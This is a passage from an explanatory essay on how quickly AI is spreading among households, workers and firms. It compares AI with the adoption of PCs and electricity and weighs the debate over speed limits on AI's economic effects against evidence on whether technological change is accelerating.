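People can start using ChatGPT for free, while IBM's first PC cost $1,565 in 1981 (more than $5,000 in today's money) without a monitor or disk drive. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that high prices also put people off buying PCs in the 1990s. Buying a PC was a stronger sign that a household expected to use it than opening a free ChatGPT account is today.

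Bick and colleagues' results fit this explanation. At work, where employers usually paid for the computers, AI and PCs spread at similar speeds in their first two or three years. At home, where families had to pay for a PC themselves, AI spread about seven times as widely as PCs had. Price is unlikely to be the only reason, since early PCs were also hard to use and had fewer uses at home.

AI also benefited because ChatGPT's first users already had a device and an internet connection. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2024), one of the researchers behind the surveys described home computers and the internet as "base layers" for AI. Someone who wanted electricity in 1900, by contrast, had to wait for a power company to reach their street and then pay an electrician to wire the house.

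Far fewer people pay for AI than use it. According to figures that Epoch AI took from press reports, ChatGPT had 6 million paying users out of 110 million in January 2024 and 20 million out of 500 million in April 2025. The number of paying users more than tripled, but their share fell from about 5.5% to 4%. Even paying users spent much less than PC buyers, since the standard subscription cost $20 a month. These figures count accounts, not households, so they cannot be compared directly with the 8% of American households that owned a computer in 1984.

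AI's rapid spread is weak evidence of how much people value it, because trying a free service takes so little commitment. But free users should count fully in estimates of how soon a fault in AI could affect millions of people, because they face the same faults as anyone who pays for the same model.

### Workers and firms

Firms appear to adopt AI more slowly than their employees do. In October 2026, 24% of American firms with employees used AI in at least one business function, according to the Census Bureau figures that Esposito and Zhang cite. The share rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 10% in October 2025 under the bureau's earlier, narrower question, and from 17% to 24% in eleven months under the broader one.

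Firms' use of AI grew by about 3 percentage points a year under the old question and nearly 8 under the new one, but its yearly percentage growth slowed from about 60% to about 45%. Part of the rise in points may come from the new question's wider definition, so the figures do not show clearly that adoption by firms has accelerated.

Weighting firms by the size of their workforce narrows the gap between firms' and workers' use of AI but does not close it. The Census Bureau's weighted figure is 32%, so even if every employee of the firms that use AI used it themselves, they would not account for the 40.5% of workers who used it in August. Some of the others probably work for governments or themselves, which a survey of firms may miss, and some firms have adopted AI since the Census survey. The rest must use it at firms that do not report using AI, since employees can easily open a chatbot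 without asking anyone.

Epoch AI used spending data from Ramp, a corporate card company, to estimate in 2025 that nearly 40% of American businesses were paying for AI, compared with the Census Bureau's figure of 10% that October. Epoch AI adjusted for Ramp's many technology and finance customers, but warned that firms using Ramp may adopt new products earlier than others in the same industry. One employee's subscription on a company card could also count as adoption, even if nobody else at the firm used AI.

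## What speeds and what slows the spread of AI

Firms have been slower than their employees to adopt AI because they have more to change. An employee can open a chatbot on a phone they already own, but an insurer that wants AI to process claims has to connect it to the company's records, decide who will check its decisions and find new work for the staff who used to make them. AI reached individuals quickly because phones, networks and data centres were already in place. Its spread through the rest of the economy depends on slower changes, such as redesigning work and building new power supplies.

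### Infrastructure already in place

When ChatGPT came out in 2022, most adults in rich countries had a smartphone and fast internet access. Amazon had begun renting out servers in 2006, and by 2022 cloud computing was a large industry, so OpenAI could run its models in Microsoft's data centres. In 2023 OpenAI released a phone app through Apple's app store, which had opened in 2008 and handled downloads, updates and subscription payments.

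In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) attribute AI's fast adoption partly to this existing digital infrastructure. They also note that people can use AI by typing or speaking, without special training.

Electricity needed generating stations, street wires and rewired buildings before it could spread. Edison's early stations produced direct current, which could serve customers only within about a mile, so a city needed many stations. Power companies wired towns first because each mile of line reached more customers there. Farms waited more than 30 years longer, according to Appel and colleagues.

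AI is spreading unevenly. In 2025, people in Singapore used Anthropic's Claude 4.6 times as much as expected from the country's working-age population, while people in Nigeria used it a fifth as much as expected. Income probably matters in several ways, but people without a reliable internet connection have to wait for one, as farmers once waited for power lines.

AI's fast start is weak evidence that societies now absorb technology faster, because other industries had already spent decades on the slowest part of the work. That earlier work does little to help firms reorganise, and slow reorganisation is what delayed the gains from electricity in factories.

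### Electric motors in factories

By 1900, power stations had been running in New York and London for almost twenty years, but they had hardly made business more efficient, as History News Network recounts. In *Computer and Dynamo*, the Stanford economic historian Paul David compared this delay with the slow productivity gains from computers.

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned long steel shafts under the ceiling of every floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, explains that the whole network turned all day, however few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if another layout suited the work better.

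The first factories to adopt electricity replaced the engine and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the new motors stood in the basement beside the steam engines they had replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. Some manufacturers then divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Eventually they put a motor on every machine, which let them remove the shafts, arrange the machines in the order of the work and switch each one on only when needed.

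Steam engines supplied about 80% of the power for factory machinery around 1900. By 1929, electric motors supplied about 78%, some 45 years after a factory first used one. The gains in productivity came late in this period. Calculations from Devine's data show that output per hour of work in American manufacturing rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919 and by 72% between 1919 and 1929. Output per unit of capital had halved since 1879 but rose by about 50% in the 1920s. Electricity does not explain all of these gains, because the moving assembly line spread in the same years, although separate motors made such lines easier to lay out.

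David's main explanation for the delay, quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, is that the old factories still worked. An owner with a sound steam-powered building would have lost money by scrapping it. Habit mattered too. Devine describes how manufacturers first saw electricity as a way to bring power to the factory and only later as a way to distribute it inside. A few older plants still used electric motors to turn line shafts in the 1960s.

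A firm's existing routines and records can slow its adoption of AI, much as factories built around line shafts slowed the adoption of electric power. Appel and colleagues found that models need the right background information to do complex work, so some firms may have to modernise their data before AI is much use to them. This can be expensive, but a database is easier to replace than a factory, so the forty-year delay in electrifying factories is a poor guide to how long AI will take to spread.

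AI changes much faster than electric motors did. A factory owner could plan a building around motors that would work the same way for decades, but a firm that spends a year redesigning its work around one AI model may finish after the developer has withdrawn that model. The replacement may be better, but the firm still has to test it, and some of the redesign may no longer make sense.

New firms can avoid much of this problem because they have no old routines to replace, but they take time to grow. Esposito and Zhang found that American firms that first hired employees in 1978 or later accounted for 42% of private payroll jobs by 1998. Even in the computer era, older firms still provided most of these jobs after twenty years.

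### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising around a useful technology can make it look unproductive for years. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). When a firm adopts a general-purpose technology, it also invests in training, software and new ways of working. Official statistics count the cost of the labour that goes into these investments but miss much of the value it creates.

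Suppose a firm has 100 employees and produces $10 million of goods a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to $9 million with the same number of employees, so measured productivity falls by 10%. Two years later, all 100 are back at their usual jobs and output is $11 million, so measured productivity is 22% above its low point. The fall overstates the firm's loss because it leaves out the value of the redesign, and the rise overstates the later improvement because part of it is a return on that earlier work. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like a J.

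The error in measured productivity growth is roughly

a × k - b × i

Here k is the growth rate of the unrecorded assets, and i is the growth rate of spending on them. The variable a is the share of income that the assets earn, and b is the share of output that goes into making them. Early on, spending rises quickly while the assets earn little, so the error is negative. Later, spending levels off while the assets keep growing, and the error becomes positive.

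For computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that American productivity in 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figures showed. They inferred the investment missing from those figures partly from companies' stock market values, so an overvalued market would make it look too large. The theory is also hard to apply to the present, because productivity would dip in the same way if firms were wasting their money on AI, and only later results can show whether they were.

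### Widespread but shallow use

Even people with the same job differ widely in whether they use AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, St. Louis Fed, August 2026) draws on four surveys of workers between August 2025 and May 2026. Each respondent saw a list of the ten most important tasks in their occupation, picked the ones they regularly did, and said which of those they had used generative AI for.

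Bick and colleagues describe workers' use of AI as "widespread but shallow". Workers use AI across many occupations and tasks, but in most of these, fewer than half of workers use it. Use is highest in business, finance and computing jobs, and for tasks such as data analysis and writing. It is lowest in personal services and in work with people or equipment, where liability for accidents may also discourage it.

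Other researchers have scored occupations and tasks by how well AI should suit them. Depending on which score is used, these predictions explain between 5% and 53% of the differences in adoption between occupations. Clerical workers use AI less than the scores predict, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. Highly independent workers tend to use it more.

AI's capabilities therefore explain only part of its adoption. If they explained all of it, people doing the same task would mostly make the same choice about using AI. But two people who both "prepare reports" may write very different reports, so some non-users may have good reasons not to use it. The survey also counts any use for a task, whether AI drafts the whole report or corrects one sentence.

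In chat records from AI companies, the ten most common tasks account for 46% to 61% of use, compared with 22% in the survey. Bick and colleagues attribute much of the gap to misclassification. A program that reads a chat usually doesn't know the user's job, so it may label a lawyer's work on a contract as general editing. Chat records may therefore make AI use look more concentrated than it is.

### Checking and releasing the work

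When AI speeds up one part of a job, the remaining parts limit how much faster the whole job gets. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

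A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, shows how this can happen. If a share f of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 - f) + f/s)

A 180% rise means s is 2.8. For releases to rise by 30%, coding would have to make up about 36% of the work of releasing software (f = 0.36). Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%. These figures are only illustrative, because 180% was the largest effect, some of the extra code may have been of little value, and programmers may have put more into each release. But the formula shows why a much better coding model may bring only slightly more software until something also speeds up testing, review and decisions about what to build.

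Human checking also limits how much firms save as AI gets cheaper. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a firm gives a one-hour task to AI when

p × k + w × v < w

Here p is the price of computing and k is the amount the task needs, including retries. The hourly wage is w, and v is the number of hours a person spends checking and correcting the result. If the wage is $40, the computing costs $2 and checking takes 15 minutes, the task costs $12 with AI. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the cost falls only to $10.20, because $10 of it is the checker's time. At that point, a more reliable model would save the firm far more than a cheaper one.

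### Chips and electricity

New users can use AI on devices they already have, but chips in a data centre must process their requests. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

The capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, has grown faster. Across all chips sold to date, it rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026). Newer chips were the main reason, and Epoch AI expects growth to slow.

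This is much faster than the recent growth in users, about 50% a year for both ChatGPT and Gemini. A chip shortage is therefore more likely to limit AI use per person than the number of users. A user who moves from asking a few questions a day to running an agent for hours may need hundreds of times as much computing power.

The chips also need electricity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* reported that xAI's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, had an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. More efficient chips only partly offset the growth in demand for power. If each year's chips did 40% more computing per watt while total computing power sold grew 2.5-fold, the power needed for new chips would still grow about 1.8-fold a year.

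Power grids expand more slowly than data centres. According to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025), a data centre takes two to three years to build, while a new transmission line in an advanced economy takes four to eight, with permits accounting for much of the wait. Waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. The agency estimated that grid delays put about 20% of planned data centres at risk.

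New power plants also take years to come online. Those completed in the United States in 2023 typically took nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation, up from less than two years in 2008, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2024). Some developers avoid the queue by generating their own power, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis, but turbines also need permits, and their manufacturers have long backlogs of orders.

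Computing capacity has grown quickly despite these limits. They matter more as data centres get larger, because a site that needs a gigawatt is much harder to connect to the grid than one that needs 100 megawatts.

### The case for speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limits like these exist at every stage between a new AI method and its effects on society. Narayanan lists unreliable products, users' learning curves, safety and the need to change organisations and laws. He and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if the models keep improving quickly. In AI as Normal Technology, they write that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so an AI could not overcome them by improving its own design.

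They think the limits are strictest where mistakes can injure people. Developers have to learn from a system's failures in real use, and they can't safely expand that use all at once. This is why self-driving cars took more than two decades. Each improvement let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, which led to the next improvement, but safety limited how far each round could go. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan gives the consequences of errors as a reason AI research tools have worked better than shopping agents. A person can check a report before acting on it, but a mistaken purchase costs money immediately.

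Narayanan and Kapoor also draw on evidence from about 50 systems that predict people's behaviour, for example to assess criminals or insurance customers. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old, and none used the newest kinds of AI. They attribute much of this lag to safety, because complex models are harder to test for every situation.

They also cite a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. This example partly undermines their argument, because the danger did not slow the tool's spread. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that 170 hospitals and care providers had adopted the tool without any review by the Food and Drug Administration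 (FDA), the American drug and device regulator.

Safety checks slow the spread of AI in medicine less than the field's reputation suggests, because they work only where someone has the money and authority to insist on them. Stanford Medicine (2025) notes that FDA regulation doesn't cover many of the systems that help doctors make decisions, and that a tool may have changed by the time a clinical trial of it ends. Hospitals can test tools themselves, but some can't afford to, according to Harvard University's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026).

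In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the limits do not apply to everyone, since an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. For example, a criminal who uses AI to break into computers does not need approval from a compliance department.

### The reply from faster forecasters

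The AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the wrong adopters. It says the boldest users, not the most cautious, set the pace at which AI spreads. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training before it installs a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can ask a chatbot about a treatment plan without telling anyone.

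The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In the American Medical Association's survey, only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The questions differ, and neither figure shows how often doctors follow the advice. But doctors could start using chatbots in either way without a hospital's approval, so rules for medical devices may do little to slow this use.

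The disagreement is partly about which date matters. Cotra says the most cautious professions will determine when AI has taken over every job, but she is more concerned with where the first explosive effects appear. Those could come from AI companies, which face few rules and know their own products well. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique from 2026, adds that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology. That is true, but Narayanan and Kapoor set out to describe institutions.

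A stronger reply is that capable AI agents could remove the obstacles. In Appel and colleagues' report, the economist Anton Korinek observes that skilled workers used to figure out how to apply a new technology, and that AI might now do this itself. OpenAI already sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere fit AI into their work. If agents could do those engineers' job, including cleaning up records and testing the results, many more firms could afford to reorganise.

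The AI Futures Project makes the much more speculative suggestion that superintelligent AI could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. An AI agent can fill in a permit application in minutes, but officials still decide whether to grant it, and neighbours can still object. American air traffic control depends on mid-20th-century technology, although everyone involved knows the problems this causes. Better software alone would not make the people responsible agree on a replacement.

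The group also rejects the idea that learning has to be slow. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so it sees the decades spent on self-driving cars as a sign that current AI learns inefficiently. The comparison leaves out the sixteen years teenagers have already spent learning how the world works. And even if a car learned quickly, its developers would still have to test it over many miles to show that it rarely crashes.

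### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Cotra and Narayanan agreed on several findings that would be evidence against speed limits. One is that AI trained on games, code and simulations can handle messy real-world tasks, such as booking travel, with little practice. Another is an agent that can reliably plan a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan said such an agent would convince him because he doesn't expect high costs to last. He would also change his mind substantially if AI companies let their own systems make decisions across broad areas, including purchasing and managing teams.

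*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), proposes two signs that governments should stop relying on slow forecasts. One is that an AI completes on its own software projects that last several weeks, and the other is that more than half of AI research is substantially automated.

AI may already do most of the research at Anthropic. The company's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain in productivity, which by Amdahl's law is possible only if AI speeds up at least 92% of their work. If the true gain were only twofold, the minimum would be 50%. The staff's estimate is not proof, because self-reported gains are often too high and AI can speed up a task without automating it.

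METR found in November that models did worse when the work called for judgment, which is evidence against handing over decisions to them in addition to tasks. An agent that reorganises a company needs that kind of judgment, because no automatic check can show in advance whether a new way of working will succeed.

Outside AI companies, the gap between coding and software releases can help show whether the limits on AI's spread are easing. If releases begin to catch up with coding, agents are probably taking over some of the testing and review that now slows them. If coding keeps growing and releases do not, the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe still apply even in software, where mistakes usually do little harm and there are few rules.

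## Whether technological change as a whole is accelerating

New technologies reach most countries much sooner after their invention than they did in the nineteenth century, and information technology has improved at a rising rate. Invention as a whole shows no such speed-up, and American productivity has grown more slowly since 1970 than in the fifty years before. AI's quick arrival around the world therefore fits a trend about two centuries old. AI arrived even sooner than that trend would predict, but its rate of improvement is more unusual than its quick arrival.

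People who say that technological change is accelerating may mean that technologies spread faster or improve faster, that more inventions appear, or that productivity grows faster. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a new phone could reach every country within a year without helping anyone produce more per hour of work.

### Adoption lags over two centuries

An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a particular country. Good records of the arrival are rare, so Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, inferred the date from how use grew afterwards. Growth is usually fastest just after a technology arrives. Leaving out the adjustments for income, their model is roughly

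ln(use) = a + b t + c ln(t - v - D)

Here t is the year, v is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The last term adds c/(t - v - D) to the yearly growth rate, so it adds ten times as much five years after arrival as fifty years after. If a country's curve is still bending sharply, the technology probably arrived recently. The constant a sets the height of the curve, which reflects how intensively the country uses the technology. Comin and Hobijn estimated b and c from American data and used them for every country.

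For steam and motor ships, which date from 1788, the model gives arrival dates of 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. These dates summarise how each country's merchant fleet grew, so Nigeria's is 1959 even though steamships had visited its ports long before then.

Comin and Hobijn had enough data for 1,278 country-technology pairs, covering 15 technologies. They discarded about a third of the estimates, mostly because these implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention. Among the rest, the average lag between invention and adoption was 47 years, or 45 in the published version, Comin and Hobijn (2010). On average, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later than another. This trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers or the internet.

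Part of the trend may arise because the records stop in 2003, so a technology invented in 1983 could not show a lag of more than twenty years. This matters little for the internet, which had reached almost every country by 2003, but it could shorten the average lag for other recent inventions.

### Earlier arrival and lower intensity

Adoption lags have shortened most in poorer countries. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) extended the method to 25 technologies and compared a group of rich, mostly Western countries with the rest of the world. By its fitted trends, a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to reach a typical rich country and 79 years to reach a typical country elsewhere. For a technology invented in 1980, the lags were about 11 and 15 years, so the gap had shrunk from 42 years to 4.

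The gap in intensity of use widened instead. After allowing for income, countries outside the rich group used a technology from 1820 about 55% as intensively as rich countries did, but a technology from 1980 only about 25% as much. This trend fits the data much less closely than the trend in lags, explaining only about a tenth of the variation between countries and technologies. Still, the published version, Comin and Mestieri (2018), attributes the growing income gap of the twentieth century to the difference in intensity.

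Countries do catch up within a single technology. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries converged by about 4% a year on average, and three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. The findings are compatible because a country can catch up quickly after a late start and then level off far below the leaders.

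*How Do New Technologies Diffuse* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) updated this work for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and copyright. It covered 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. The table shows some of its estimates.

| Technology | Year of invention used | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
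| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Solar power took longer to arrive than the telephone, so a later invention does not guarantee a shorter lag. The dates are also debatable. Fink and colleagues date electric cars to a 1973 General Motors prototype, but people were driving them in the 1890s. The 2009 date for 4G marks an upgrade to mobile networks that most countries already had.

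Fink and colleagues also report that poorer countries now use the newest digital technologies at least as intensively as rich ones. That result depends on 2G, 3G and 4G, for which the data count everyone within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. By the same estimates, developing countries use the internet only about 44% as intensively as advanced ones, and PCs only about 50% as intensively.

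Technology still moves slowly in biology and energy. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) puts the average time from the discovery of a genetically modified crop to its approval at 16.5 years, partly because breeders have to adapt each crop to local soils, pests and climates. Clean energy technologies have typically taken decades to reach even 1% of their market.

ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release, according to WIPO's *How do new technologies diffuse*, so its adoption lag, the time a technology takes to reach a country, was close to zero. But a single user is enough to count as an arrival. Use differs greatly between countries such as Singapore and Nigeria, which suggests that the gap in how intensively countries used earlier technologies persists with AI.

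### The chart of American households

The most popular evidence for faster adoption is a chart of the share of American homes that owned various products during the twentieth century, in which the later curves look steeper. Reaction Wheel's *The Illusion of Acceleration* (2024) traces the chart to W. Michael Cox and Richard Alm, who published one version in 1997 and another in the New York Times in 2008. By then Cox was chief economist of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas and Alm was its senior economics writer. The problem with the chart is what it compares. Its figures are close to those in better-documented data, although Cox and Alm were vague about their sources.

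Many of the later products were small and cheap. Observational Epidemiology (2012), a blog, points out that expensive appliances such as dishwashers spread slowly no matter when they appeared, so a shift towards smaller goods can look like acceleration. The video recorder seems to have the steepest curve, but it was already decades old. Earlier products also made some later ones more useful from the start. Somebody with an early mobile phone could call any landline, while the first telephone owners had few people to call.

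Similar charts count from inconsistent dates. Gizmodo's *No, Tech Adoption Is Not Speeding Up* criticised a 2014 chart that counted television from a demonstration in 1926 but the internet from 1991, more than twenty years after the first message on its forerunner, the Arpanet. Television's spread looks much faster when measured between two levels of ownership. The share of American homes with a television rose from 2% in 1949 to 59% in 1954.

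By that kind of measure, the PC spread more slowly than radio or television. Reaction Wheel calculates that radio took six years to go from 25% to 75% of households, television five and the PC fifteen.

A more careful study, Van den Bulte's *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* (2000), found that diffusion sped up substantially. Van den Bulte, who called the earlier evidence scant, measured the slope of the logistic curve for 31 electrical household products between 1923 and 1996. According to WIPO's summary, products took more than a decade to go from limited use to near saturation in the middle of the century, and about half as long by the 1980s. Rising incomes, low unemployment, changes in the population and the kinds of product on sale accounted for some of the acceleration. WIPO gives the PC as an example of the faster pace, which is hard to reconcile with Reaction Wheel's figure of fifteen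 years.

Epoch AI fitted trends to the popular chart. The time to reach 70% of households fell from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 in 2000, but the time to reach 10% did not fall. To make the levels comparable, Epoch AI kept only products that eventually reached 70%, so the result describes successful products. Extending the trends to 2022 implied that ChatGPT would need about 8 years to reach 10% and 10.5 years to reach 30%. ChatGPT reached those levels in about 2 and 2.5 years, measured by weekly use among individuals.

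Reaction Wheel argues that adoption speeds up within each wave of technology, as later products build on earlier ones, and slows when the next wave begins. Electrical appliances spread faster than electric lighting had, but the PC, at the start of the next wave, spread slowly. On this view, AI's early adoption was fast largely because it came late in the digital wave. The pattern fits the history of electricity and computers, but two waves are little evidence for a general law.

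Fast adoption is also a poor guide to importance. The electric carving knife reached a third of American homes in about seven years. The electric blender took about three times as long, but many more homes have one today.

### Faster-than-exponential trends in computing

Most technologies with long records have improved at a roughly constant percentage rate, as Magee and colleagues found for 28 groups of technologies. Information technology is an exception over very long periods. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) covers six measures: data stored per unit of volume, transmission speed, calculation speed, and the cost-adjusted version of each. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century, and so include punch cards and mechanical calculators.

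They fitted a curve that includes exponential growth as a special case:

y(t) = (1 + k(a + bt))^(1/k)

As k approaches zero, this becomes exp(a + bt), and the doubling time is constant. When k is negative, the doubling time shrinks each year by about 0.69 times the size of k. With a k of -0.2, for example, a doubling time of seven years would shrink by about 1.4 years per decade and reach zero after fifty years, when performance would be infinite. In all six series, k was negative and the difference from zero was statistically significant.

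Performance cannot become infinite, so the curve must fail before it reaches that point. Nagy and colleagues could not tell whether it was the right curve for past data either, because the alternatives they tested fitted almost as well or slightly better. Two exponentials joined at a break fitted slightly better in five of the six cases. The economist William Nordhaus had earlier found such a break in computing speed around the Second World War, when electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's preferred curve, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, fitted slightly worse in most cases.

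These curves imply different futures. If progress consists of separate exponentials, its growth rate rises when a better technology takes over and then stays constant until the next takeover. Under the other two curves, the rate rises continuously. The data end in the early 2000s, shortly before processor clock speeds stopped rising, so they cannot show whether the acceleration lasted.

The same question arises for AI on a much shorter timescale, because separate trend lines for reasoning models and earlier designs fit its recent progress about as well as continuous acceleration does. Neither record covers cars, crops or power stations, and there is no comparable evidence that technologies in general have begun to improve faster.

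### Research effort and research productivity

Patent offices record far more inventions than they used to. The United States granted about 62,000 invention patents in 1980 and more than 350,000 in 2019. New patent families (groups of filings that cover one invention) for generative AI rose from about 14,000 in 2023 to more than 37,800 in 2025, according to WIPO figures republished by NCIP (2026), the patent office of Belarus. These patents cover generative AI itself, so they do not show whether AI is helping people invent other things. Patent counts also rise when companies file more patents per idea.

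Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much progress each researcher produces instead. They start from the identity

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, which gives a number of "effective researchers". The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a steady growth rate of about 35% a year in continuous terms. Over the same period, the effective number of researchers working on chips rose 18-fold, so each researcher's contribution to the growth rate fell to one eighteenth of its old level, a decline of about 7% a year.

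Similarly, crop yields kept rising at a fairly steady pace while research on seeds multiplied. In the American economy as a whole, research effort grew 23-fold from the 1930s while productivity growth slowed, so research productivity fell about 41-fold. Bloom and colleagues calculate that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at the same rate.

The result depends on counting progress in percentages. A 41% improvement meant adding about 900 transistors to Intel's first microprocessor, which had 2,300, but it means adding about two billion to a chip with five billion. If every added transistor counts equally, chip researchers have become vastly more productive. Percentages suit explanations of economic growth, which economists also measure in percentages, but they do not prove that a modern engineer has fewer good ideas.

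AI could add research effort without adding researchers. If effort has to double every 13 years to offset falling research productivity, a tenfold increase would offset about 43 years of decline. This assumes that people's time is the only constraint, but laboratories, clinical trials and computing power for experiments would also have to grow, and AI can't increase those as easily.

### New drugs per dollar of research

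Drug research shows one of the steepest declines. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012) found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. By 2010 it had fallen about 80-fold. They called the trend Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards.

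This happened while the tools of drug research were improving. Chemists could make and screen far more molecules, and DNA sequencing became one of the fastest-improving technologies on record. Scannell and colleagues suggest that better tools sped up steps that were not holding companies back. They also blame stricter regulators, companies' habit of adding staff and money, and competition from old drugs. For example, a new treatment for high cholesterol has to improve on statins, which work well and cost very little.

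The decline stopped around 2010. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, 2020) reports a modest recovery and attributes it largely to better information about which biological targets cause disease. Companies also turned more to rare diseases, where trials can be smaller. American regulators approved 21 new drugs in 2010 and 50 in 2024. The recovery began well before generative AI, and a drug that AI helped to design in 2023 would normally still be in trials, so approvals can't yet show what AI has changed.

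### The dispute over disruptive research

Counts of papers and patents treat a breakthrough and a minor refinement alike. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, tried to separate them using later citations. If a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later authors should cite it without citing the work it was based on. For each paper or patent, the researchers calculated

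disruption = (F - B) / (F + B + R)

Here F is the number of later works that cite only the paper, B the number that cite both the paper and its references, and R the number that cite only the references. If 60 later works cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the references, the score is 0.4. The scale runs from -1, for work that consolidates earlier ideas, to 1.

Across 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, the average disruptiveness score fell by more than 90% for papers between 1945 and 2010 and by 79% to 92% for patents between 1980 and 2010, depending on the field. The number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same, so they became a smaller share of a much larger total, roughly as Bloom and colleagues would predict.

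Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that missing data produced most of the decline. A paper with no recorded references scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because B and R are both zero. Many older papers have no recorded references only because the database missed them. When they removed papers with no recorded references, most of the decline disappeared. Park and colleagues replied that a decline remains after they adjust for such cases.

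Longer reference lists also bias the score, as Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli argue in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2024). When authors cite more works, they are more likely to cite both a paper and its sources, which raises B and lowers the score even if research has not changed. Because both problems lower the average over time, the reported 90% fall is not a reliable measure of how much science has slowed. Bloom and colleagues' evidence is stronger because it is based on crop yields, transistors and drugs instead of citations.

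### Productivity growth and the stagnation thesis

Kurzweil predicted in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. The economist Robert Gordon argues almost the opposite in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). In his account, the century after 1870 brought electricity, running water, cars and antibiotics, which changed nearly every part of daily life and could each happen only once. Computers changed a narrower range of activities, mainly communication, entertainment and office work.

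According to Gordon, American output per hour grew by 2.8% a year between 1920 and 1970 and 1.6% a year between 1970 and 2014. He also measures growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital cannot explain. It averaged 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970 and 0.6% from 1970 to 1994. Computers and the internet helped lift it to 1.0% for the next decade, but then it dropped to 0.4%.

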